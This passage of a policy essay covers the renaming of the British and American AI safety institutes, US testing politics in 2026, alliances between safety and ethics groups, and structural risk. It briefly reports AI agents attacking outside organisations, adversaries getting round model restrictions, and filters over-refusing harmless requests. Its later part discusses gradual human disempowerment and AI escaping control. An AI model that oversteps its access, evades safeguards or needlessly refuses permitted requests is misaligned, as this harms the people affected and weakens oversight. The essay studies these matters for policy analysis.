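These cases are weak evidence of what was possible in Washington. Most leading AI developers are American, so an American institute's findings matter to powerful companies, their rivals and their critics in a way that a Japanese guide for businesses does not. The politics also differed. Japan's governing conservatives asked for a larger institute, whereas Republicans had campaigned on a promise to cancel the order behind the American one. The American draft that kept "safety" in the name is better evidence about Washington than the Japanese and Canadian cases.

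Legal footing also matters, because the Commission's powers come from a law that a single minister cannot revoke, while Lutnick remade the American institute with an announcement. The sample is also tiny, and the institutes in it influence each other. In one plan, Japanese officials used AISI as their model for size and described the British and American move towards security.

The comparison is more useful for judging Kyle's decision. Canada is the closest match to Britain, with a similar system of government, the same intelligence alliance and the same dependence on American models. Its institute kept its name, obtained more money and gained a channel for sensitive information. Japan and South Korea also kept the word "safety", and the United States still signed memoranda with them that cover work on industry standards, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. This is relevant if Kyle dropped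 the word partly to stay on good terms with the Trump administration. Companies have not avoided the word either. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined Canada and other governments in backing a "Paris call for AI safety and security", as Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

So Britain could probably have kept the name and still had its security partners and its budget. Early access to the best American models is harder to judge, because AISI had more of it than the Japanese or Canadian institutes and so had more to lose. But AISI won that access under its old name, and the new name did not prevent the restrictions of September 2026.

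## Did a national security role bring influence, and what did it cost in independence?

Presidents and prime ministers might listen more to a body that works on national security than to one that works on safety. In 2026 the Trump administration began to treat advanced AI as a security threat, and in June it forced a company to take its newest models offline. But cabinet secretaries and White House staff made that decision, apparently with little help from the American center. That year the center also lost two directors and stopped publishing its results. AISI had more influence in Britain and kept publishing, but it has no more legal protection than the American center.

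### The April appointment

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, then replaced him within days. The department said Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when officials changed their minds and selected Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarised a different account from the Washington Post, in which officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer wrote that the White House intervened four days after he started, partly out of dislike of the company.

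The accounts differ on whether Burns had taken up the post and on who wanted him gone. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances better. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop limits on using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. A government could reasonably hesitate to let someone who recently worked at an AI company run the body that tests models from that company and its rivals, but the Commerce Department did not give Mitchell that reason.

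Safety advocates lost a director with inside knowledge of two of the leading companies, but the center kept some of its expertise. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, was still its head of AI safety in July.

### Testing agreements and published reports

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described pre-release tests of new models and other research. Safety advocates had wanted agreements like these since 2023, and the center obtained them eleven months after the word "safety" was removed from its name.

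Six days later, the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to the center's general page. The department did not explain why. Deleting the page did not itself cancel the agreements, and in July Transformer still listed managing such agreements among the center's tasks. But the public could no longer read the government's description of them at that link.

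A more serious change came on 2 June, when Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary process in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. He assigned the tests to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend networks and essential services. According to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, the three agencies would build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can carry out cyber attacks, and would decide how capable a model must be to fall under it. The director of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

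The order gave only a consultative role in AI testing to the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testing unit. The new process covers only cyber capabilities. It leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, two of the dangers that worry safety advocates most.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration set up the new process. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The center would continue testing models internally. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already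 doing.

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He supported the order's aims and wanted the NSA and the center to work together. His main example was the center's public assessments of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. He argued that businesses could avoid those models if they read about the security flaws. The pause had therefore stopped work that served the administration's own aim of competing with China. The center was still not publishing in November.

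### The decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which had been released only that week. Another company had apparently warned the government that foreign adversaries could get round the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Anthropic then took both models offline. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins called the government's action unprecedented.

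Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the people who mattered in the days that followed. Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, later discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he had no formal responsibility for testing AI. Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, helped reopen talks with Anthropic because Bessent had persuaded her that Mythos could affect the financial system. Cairncross and Bessent clashed over the response.

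Fall, the center's director, held technical meetings in Washington. Transformer reported that officials had briefed him on the models' capabilities and that his staff seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that their evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It also said the center was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both outlets relied largely on unnamed sources, and a secret evaluation could have carried more weight than outsiders knew. That seems unlikely in Anthropic's case, because the government acted ten days after Trump signed the order, before the agencies could have set up the tests he had asked for.

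Some safety advocates still saw good news in the episode, because a government had shown that it could make a company withdraw a powerful model, a power AISI has never had. But officials used a law about foreign access to American technology. That law would probably not help with a dangerous model that only Americans used, or with one that escaped its developer's control without any foreigner's help. Officials also did not publish the evidence behind the order, so Anthropic's rivals and others could not learn from it what would get a model blocked.

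### July to November

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department said it would name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in early November.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use, or the date companies would start taking part (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). That month, members of Congress asked why the center's assessments had stopped.

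In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force was to consult groups including consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also joined.

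Eight days later The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters summarised the story in a report carried by the Wisconsin radio station WHBL. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the center about six months earlier. If so, the White House helped manage it from around the time Burns lost his job, two months before the center stopped publishing.

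The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* then described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department has confirmed the three transfers, so the informal arrangement may be a first step in the October plan or a substitute for it.

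By the end of the month, the plan had already lost one of its two supervisors. Trump fired Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the change (Wall Street Journal, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Clayton took over the post until the Senate could confirm a successor, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*. Any of the center's officials who had moved under Cairncross would now answer to Clayton, who oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies.

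### How security leads to secrecy

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into software most banks use. A detailed report would help the banks repair the flaw, but it could also help thieves exploit it before it was fixed, so officials have a good reason to withhold at least the method. If they classify the results, only people with security clearances can check them, and someone has to decide who else may see them. Under the June order, that decision belongs to the director of the NSA, whom the president can fire at any time.

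Presidential control rests on similar reasoning. Defending the country is among a president's central duties, and American law gives him a lot of room to judge threats. Export controls let his officials act quickly and explain very little. By contrast, a consumer protection agency that wanted to ban a product would normally have to publish evidence, hear objections and defend its decision in court.

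Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael presents model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, which overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Safety advocates have another reason to worry, because they rely on outsiders being able to compare a company's claims about a model with a government tester's findings. Other critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but nobody outside the government could now tell if it did.

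Security can't justify all of the secrecy, however. AISI regularly reports how well a model performed without explaining how to repeat the attack, and it published an account of its own agents' attacks on real organisations within weeks of discovering them. The American pause covered the center's model assessments in general, although Trump's order dealt only with cyber capabilities. Officials could have withheld the sensitive parts and kept publishing the rest.

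Motives other than security also seemed to play a part in the center's troubles that year. Burns's connection to Anthropic was a political liability, and the disputes between the Treasury and the cyber director were at least partly about who had authority. When officials can cite national security without giving details, it is hard to tell these motives from real concern about attackers.

### The case for being close to the White House

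In June the center had the technical staff, and may have had the relevant test results, but other people made the decision. Its defenders could argue that this happened because the center was too far from the White House. A small office inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, has to pass its findings through several layers of officials before they reach anyone who can act. A White House official made this argument to The Information, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions. The Associated Press noted the hope that being closer would also bring the center prominence and money.

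This may turn out to be right. Transformer reported in July that the center would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, which is more than the June order promised. A safety official who can warn the president's advisers directly may do more good than one who publishes a careful report the advisers don't read.

This has produced little so far. In November the center's regular budget was still $10 million, although Congress sets that figure and a month is too soon to expect a change. Access also depends on which advisers have influence with the president. Of the officials whose influence Axios described in June, Cairncross had left by late November and Stephen Miller had replaced Wiles as chief of staff. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, left his post in March, but press reports said he still helped delay the June order until its review period was cut from 90 days to 30. An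 informal reporting line can also disappear when officials leave, and staff who depend on it have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

A better arrangement would have given the center's officials a place in the discussions and let them publish. The House committee's June bill would achieve part of this.

### AISI inside the British government

Britain has come closer to this arrangement. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so one of the people who ran the tests could explain the results to him directly. Transformer wrote that AISI fed its work into regulatory regimes and worked with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the American center. The comparison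 is slightly unfair, since the center may have reported its findings to the companies privately.

AISI's influence also depends on a few people. Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and the security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) did not name a new adviser to the prime minister, and nothing requires the next one to come from AISI.

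Her two jobs also carried a risk to AISI's independence that got less attention than events in Washington. Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for helping to set up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. She was therefore helping both to attract AI investment and to run the body that looks for dangers in AI. There is no sign that this affected any test, and AISI's published findings were often awkward for the companies that ministers were trying to attract. But a prime minister could reasonably ask for different people to do the two jobs.

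AISI answers to Parliament through ministers, and MPs can also question its leaders directly. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had struggled to get a meeting. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he told de Zoete. The committee had asked in July, as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that AISI did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

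AISI had replied by then, so the complaint was that its answer was late and unhelpful. During the delay, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and discovered that its agents had attacked outside organisations, which may explain why it was slow to reply. Those events also gave MPs better reasons to want a meeting. De Zoete wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that month about Anthropic's refusal to provide Mythos 5.1, so he was not avoiding Parliament altogether.

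AISI's standing in government has not given it legal power over developers, so it could only report Anthropic's refusal. The attention of British ministers also has limited effect, because most of the companies AISI tests are American, and officials in Washington took Anthropic's models offline in June. AISI has more of its government's attention than the American center does, but the American government can do more about the leading developers.

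### One sixth or one eighth

Press reports seem to conflict on how much more funding AISI has than the center. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the center's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times.

The estimates of AISI's budget behind these ratios are fairly close, at a little under $90 million and about $80 million. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer counted half of the American center's two-year loan and the Associated Press left it out.

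Transformer's ratio better shows what the center could spend in 2026, but the Associated Press's is more useful for judging its prospects, because the loan will run out. The gap is wide by either measure, and neither ratio seems to include the extra £120 million that British ministers announced in October.

Funding explains some of the difference in influence, since a larger staff can test more models and attend more meetings. It doesn't explain why the center stopped publishing, which saved hardly any money. Budgets for AI testing also didn't decide who had influence in June. The Treasury became a leading voice on Anthropic's models, although the Brennan Center judged that the department lacked the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks.

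### Name, administration or legal footing

Both bodies had dropped "safety" from their names by mid-2025, so their names cannot explain why they fared so differently. The American center also worked under its security remit for a year before the pause, publishing two assessments of DeepSeek's models and reaching agreements with three large companies in that time.

The security mandate made the pause easier to defend. Lutnick had told the center to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and focus on threats to national security, so its staff had little basis to object when security officials wanted silence. An institute with a duty to inform the public could at least have cited that duty. But Mythos would have alarmed the officials who defend American networks whatever the center was called, and Trump would probably still have turned to the NSA.

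The administration's own conduct is a better explanation. Its quarrel with Anthropic probably led the center to lose a director, its officials fought over who was in charge, and it left the permanent director's job vacant for months. British governments made none of these choices. AISI also moved closer to the head of government in July 2026 and kept publishing, so a testing body can be close to power without being silenced.

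No law protected Burns, required the center to publish or gave it a role in decisions about models, so officials could change all of this with a few instructions. AISI's legal position is just as weak, so the law cannot explain the difference between the two countries either, though it does affect how much damage an unfriendly government can do.

Writing the center into law, as some safety advocates want, would probably give it only limited protection by itself. Congress created CISA by statute, yet the administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The House committee's bill would leave publication to the director's discretion, so a pause like the one in June would still be lawful. The Brennan Center wants Congress to consider an independent authority that would test advanced models and perhaps license them.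 To protect such a body from a hostile president, lawmakers would probably also need to give its director a fixed term and require it to publish at least a summary of every test.

Britain has no such law. AISI publishes because its managers and ministers want it to, and a future prime minister could tell it to stop without asking Parliament.

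## Did the change break a coalition with AI ethics groups?

The coalition was loose, and it has mostly held. In Britain, the main link between the two sides was a government remit that covered both their subjects. Kyle's announcement in February 2025 annoyed several ethics groups, and safety advocates did little to defend the work he dropped. In the United States, groups from both sides signed the same letters to Congress before and after Lutnick replaced the US institute.

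### The older quarrel

Safety advocates and ethics groups had argued with each other for years before any government renamed an institute. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the dispute to two arguments.

The first, which they call the distraction argument, comes from the ethics side. Its proponents say that extinction caused by AI is a remote possibility, while biased hiring software harms people now, mostly people who already have little power. Talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to the remote danger leaves less for the people being harmed now and delays justice for them. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this complaint in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Effective altruism is a movement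 that treats reducing the risk of extinction as a moral priority, and it has strongly influenced safety research.

Safety advocates often reply by comparing the stakes. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Few people would dispute that extinction is worse than discrimination, but that justifies neglecting discrimination only if work on the two problems competes for the same people and money.

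AI safety and AI ethics don't seem to have competed much in published research. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. This counts against the strict version of the argument that safety distracts from ethics, though ministers' attention may be more limited than conference space. AISI, with its tiny programme on bias, is also a poor example of the argument.

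The second, the scoping argument, goes in the opposite direction. It is that calls for justice or inclusion are too broad for an engineer to act on, because nobody can translate them directly into a change in how a model is built or trained. This is unfair to much of the work on bias. The British project that had language models rank nearly identical CVs produced specific results for each model, and so did AISI's test of career advice. The argument is stronger against the demand that affected communities help decide whether a system is built at all. No test of a finished model can settle that, though a legislature could still act on the demand.

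### How rarely the two sides write together

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure how separate the two research communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard the irrelevant matches. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

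Next they linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall rate because a collaboration between camps counts against each camp's rate but only once in the overall rate.

The divide is real, but two other results make it look less stark. Just over half of the 4,564 researchers in the network had used terms from both lists in their work, so many do not fit clearly in either camp. The links between the camps also depend on a few prolific people, but most of that concentration is typical of research in general. Roytburg and Miller call these links fragile because 1% of researchers lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, but the figure was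 still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs were within five links of each other, against 21.5% expected by chance.

The renamings cannot explain much of this gap, because the data go back to 2020 and conference papers take months to write. Co-authorship is also a poor guide to political alliances, since a civil rights lawyer and a researcher who studies deceptive models can lobby the same senator without ever writing a paper together.

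Using a different method, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found even less contact. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including some from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored how far each paper dealt with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both. They sorted the papers into four groups:

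- Disengagement, where a paper largely ignores the other field. This covered 95.4% of papers.
- Compartmentalised coexistence, where a paper mentions the other field's concerns but does not engage with its positions (72 papers).
- Critical bridging, where a paper deals seriously with the disagreements and looks for common ground (59 papers).
- Radical confrontation, where a paper rejects the other field's framing (32 papers).

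Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers were. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's scores by hand and agreed only moderately with it until they reread the disputed cases alongside its explanations. The 95.4% figure is also weak evidence of hostility, because an author writing about how a model handles noisy data has no particular reason to discuss discrimination.

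Many people who measure this gap want to close it. Roytburg and Miller call for shared tests, joint conferences and combined methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that merging the communities is feasible, given their different priorities and funders. They suggest it may not be desirable either, because two independent lines of inquiry can preserve ideas that a forced merger would dilute. If they are right, a government that moves bias out of a safety institute does not necessarily harm either field, provided the work continues elsewhere. It is unclear whether the work continued in Britain.

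They recommend that the two fields work on five shared problems rather than merge. The first two are what a test can and cannot prove about an AI system and how safeguards interfere with each other. The third is how openly developers should release models, given the risks of both misuse and concentrated power. The other two are the joint behaviour of many AI systems and public oversight of companies that are racing each other.

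The problem of interfering safeguards is directly relevant to AISI. Silva notes several studies in which toxic-language filters and training meant to improve models' behavior disadvantaged racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. AISI helps companies strengthen their safeguards against misuse, and a stronger filter may also refuse more harmless requests from some groups. Since February 2025, checking for such effects has been outside the institute's stated focus.

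### Does bias belong to safety?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. On this definition, a study of biased medical software and a study of AI-assisted terrorism are both safety research. They reject two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems and one that makes it a branch of safety engineering, which analyses hazards in machines and other engineered systems.

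They say a good definition should explain why the work that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and should help to reduce harm. They think theirs explains this because preventing harm is the common aim of otherwise very different projects, and that it helps to reduce harm by making funders and officials judge each project on its merits instead of by which community it comes from. They conclude that researchers on social harms should take part in political discussions of AI safety.

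The definition does not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, and most work on justice for people AI has already harmed, because the main aim there is not to prevent harm. An ethics group could therefore accept their argument and still object that even a safety institute with the broadest remit would leave out part of the group's work.

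The second test is the weak point because it depends on politics. If hostile politicians would close a broad institute but tolerate a narrow one, the narrow definition might prevent more harm. The evidence that dropping bias from its remit saved the US institute is weak, however. Defining a field also doesn't settle what one public body should work on. British ministers could have agreed that bias is a safety problem and given it to the equality regulator, so long as the regulator had the money and access to do the work.

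### What each side said in February 2025

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave the fullest criticism of Kyle's decision. He accepted that dealing with national security threats was an essential duty of government and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", according to UKAuthority. But he said officials still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He also told Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that the government seemed to be signalling that discrimination was no longer a priority.

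The fact-checking charity Full Fact was harsher. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was particularly worried that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide for themselves. UKTN, a British technology news site, reported that he also thought it "simply incorrect" to leave bias and transparency out of work on AI safety.

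DSIT replied to UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". That is close to the truth about AISI's published work, but it is an awkward thing to tell groups whose subjects had been in the founding remit. The department added that it remained committed to tackling bias by supporting regulators and innovation in the market.

AISI's website changed at the same time. Politico, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" and that references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare had disappeared. AISI had also stopped giving "public accountability" as a reason for testing models. Safety advocates also had an interest in that phrase, since they want companies to answer to someone outside.

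Transformer, a newsletter that takes catastrophic risk seriously, gave the change its clearest welcome. It described the change as a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks, and argued that pairing ethics with safety had made it harder to tackle either the politics or the substance of the most severe dangers. In its view, a single policy that tried to do everything gave Republicans a reason to destroy all of it because they disliked one part. This is a political version of the scoping argument. Transformer called bias "very important" but considered it politically intractable for the time being, apart from AI's effect on jobs. It also thought Britain's main motive was to please Trump.

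The Center for AI Policy, the Washington group that defended the US institute against dismissals that month, was less pleased. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it warned against dealing only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. It was concerned about unreliable systems in power grids, in financial markets and on the battlefield. On discrimination, it wrote only that "the merit of preventing bias can be debated".

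The center was partly mistaken about AISI. Hogarth said on the day of the announcement that the institute still took seriously the risk of losing control of highly capable systems, and its later research supports this. But the center objected to a loss that safety advocates feared and not to the one the government had announced, which was the loss of the bias work. It is hard to find a safety organisation that publicly defended that work.

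None of the ethics groups said in these statements that safety advocates would not use their political influence to help them, though the groups could reasonably have reached that conclusion. Birtwistle and Dudfield blamed the government, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) focused on AISI's links with the military.

### Joint campaigns in 2025 and 2026

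If the renamings had broken the alliance, the two sides would probably have stopped campaigning together. Their responses to three attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws are one way to check.

In May 2025 a House committee approved a provision that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Five days later about 140 organisations wrote to Congress to oppose it. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) lists the signatories. They include Encode AI and ARI, two advocacy groups with ties to the safety side, as well as Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Most of the rest were unions, civil rights groups, consumer groups and children's charities.

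The signatories complained mainly about present harms, such as biased decisions in healthcare, sexualised chatbot conversations with children, and deepfakes of women and girls. They added that uncontrolled AI could help people carry out cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, but they did not mention loss of control. They acknowledged that they would disagree about other parts of the bill, but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united".

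Safety groups helped lead other campaigns against the same provision. Encode led a letter with the Young People's Alliance and two children's safety groups, Fairplay and Common Sense Media. Encode and ARI, along with Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, also helped organise a letter from lawmakers in all 50 states, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Its lead signatories were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota.

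Less than six months after Kyle's speech, the alliance was on the winning side when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The groups cannot take all the credit, because state officials from both parties had also objected.

In November 2025 the proposal to override state AI laws returned as an addition to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress* counted more than 250 organisations in the opposing coalition. Lutnick had replaced the US institute in June, between the two letters, so their signatories allow a rough comparison of before and after. Encode, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute signed both. The AI Now Institute, which had criticised the British change in February, signed the second, as did the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI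 Laws within the NDAA* (2025) lists all five.

ARI, which had welcomed Lutnick's new center, signed in May but is not on the November list. It may have preferred to campaign separately, and one group's absence is weak evidence of a split.

The alliance is narrower than the length of the lists suggests. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor the Future of Life Institute, two of the best-known safety organisations, is on either list. Encode and ARI work on more than catastrophic risk. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, recommended both, along with Fairplay and Common Sense, as places to work on AI policy (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). He noted that the groups he recommended ranged from "not at all" to "entirely" focused on catastrophic risk, and thought Fairplay would be useful mainly for experience and connections. The political alliance seems to depend on a few organisations with broad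 interests.

In June 2026 more than 130 groups opposed Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, which would block state laws about building AI models for three years. They told Congress that states were "the only enforcers in the country doing anything" to protect the public, according to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. In Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Education Fund listed threats including deepfakes, chatbots that pushed children towards suicide, and automated decisions about health, jobs and the military.

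This bill is a harder test of the alliance than the earlier ones because it offered safety advocates more money for the center and outside audits of frontier models. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years might accept a pause in state lawmaking in return for those, but an ethics group would gain much less from the deal. Trahan's later version makes the choice easier because it would override only weaker state laws. Still, such a deal seems more likely to divide the two sides than an institute's name is.

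They also do not value all state laws equally. Silva cites 2025 announcements by the governors of California and New York as examples of policy shifting from present harms to catastrophic risks.

### Lost trust and lost votes

Groups can lose the signatures, lobbying and legislative support they lend each other on a particular bill. They can also lose trust, meaning the willingness to help when their own interests are not at stake. An ethics group that trusted safety advocates might defend an institute that did no work on bias, or believe the advocates' promise to return to it later.

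No ethics group appears to have withdrawn support from a safety measure because of either renaming, and the American coalition grew between May and November 2025. But the clearest complaints about the renaming are British, and letters from American campaigns don't show whether the Ada Lovelace Institute or Full Fact would still help AISI. Britain also had no frontier-model bill that the two sides could have supported or opposed together.

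Distrust is easier to find, but most of it is older than the renamings. In a November 2026 paper, Silva and Serena Oduro, who works at Data & Society, argue that people in AI safety treat a harm as a catastrophe or as mere bias depending on who is harmed. In support, they cite Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the safety movement's ideas to eugenics. Anyone who accepts that account will not see safety advocates as allies who merely have different priorities.

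Silva's figures partly support the charge of neglect. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. The classification covered only titles and abstracts and generally counted work on social bias as ethics, so part of the gap follows from the definitions. Silva acknowledges this and also uses measures that do not depend on those labels, such as the vocabulary in each abstract. But a lack of attention to race in conference papers is weak evidence for a claim about the movement's intellectual roots.

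Distrust has not ruled out cooperation, and a single organisation can do both. Data & Society signed the May and November letters alongside Encode. The Brennan Center, which also signed both letters, has since suggested an independent testing authority. That is close to what many safety advocates want, but the Brennan Center was supporting public testing in general, not the existing security-focused center.

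Lost trust would matter most if a future British government wanted to cut AISI. Groups that work on discrimination might object less, because the institute no longer does anything for them. So far ministers have kept increasing its budget, and it has not needed those groups' help.

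## Did the change leave structural risks unmonitored?

Structural risks were left mostly unmonitored after the change, although the institutes had hardly monitored them under their old names. AISI still runs large experiments on how chatbots change people's opinions, and it published the biggest ones after the renaming. But no institute appears to track wider signs of structural risk, such as the share of national income that goes to workers. Other public bodies hold some of this data but do not collect it to monitor structural risks from AI.

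### Why this matters to safety advocates

When a government ignores AI's effects on society, some safety advocates lose along with the ethics groups that have campaigned on jobs, surveillance and corporate power for years. These advocates think slow social change could end as badly as an AI system escaping human control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state until they cannot get it back. They count this as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

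Others in the field had similar worries earlier. Paul Christiano, who in July 2026 was head of AI safety at the American center, warned in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually giving up control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction. His figure is a personal guess, but it shows that critics of the safety movement are not the only people who take the idea seriously.

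Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner intended. If they are right, AISI's growing research on alignment and control will not be enough.

### How people could lose influence without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why modern societies serve their members fairly well. People deliberately steer their societies by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. Institutions also need people's participation to function. A company needs staff and customers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks, so the people in charge have to keep everyone else reasonably healthy and cooperative. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

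AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems can do almost any job more cheaply than people, a company that keeps human staff will lose business to one that does not. People who lose their wages then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want.

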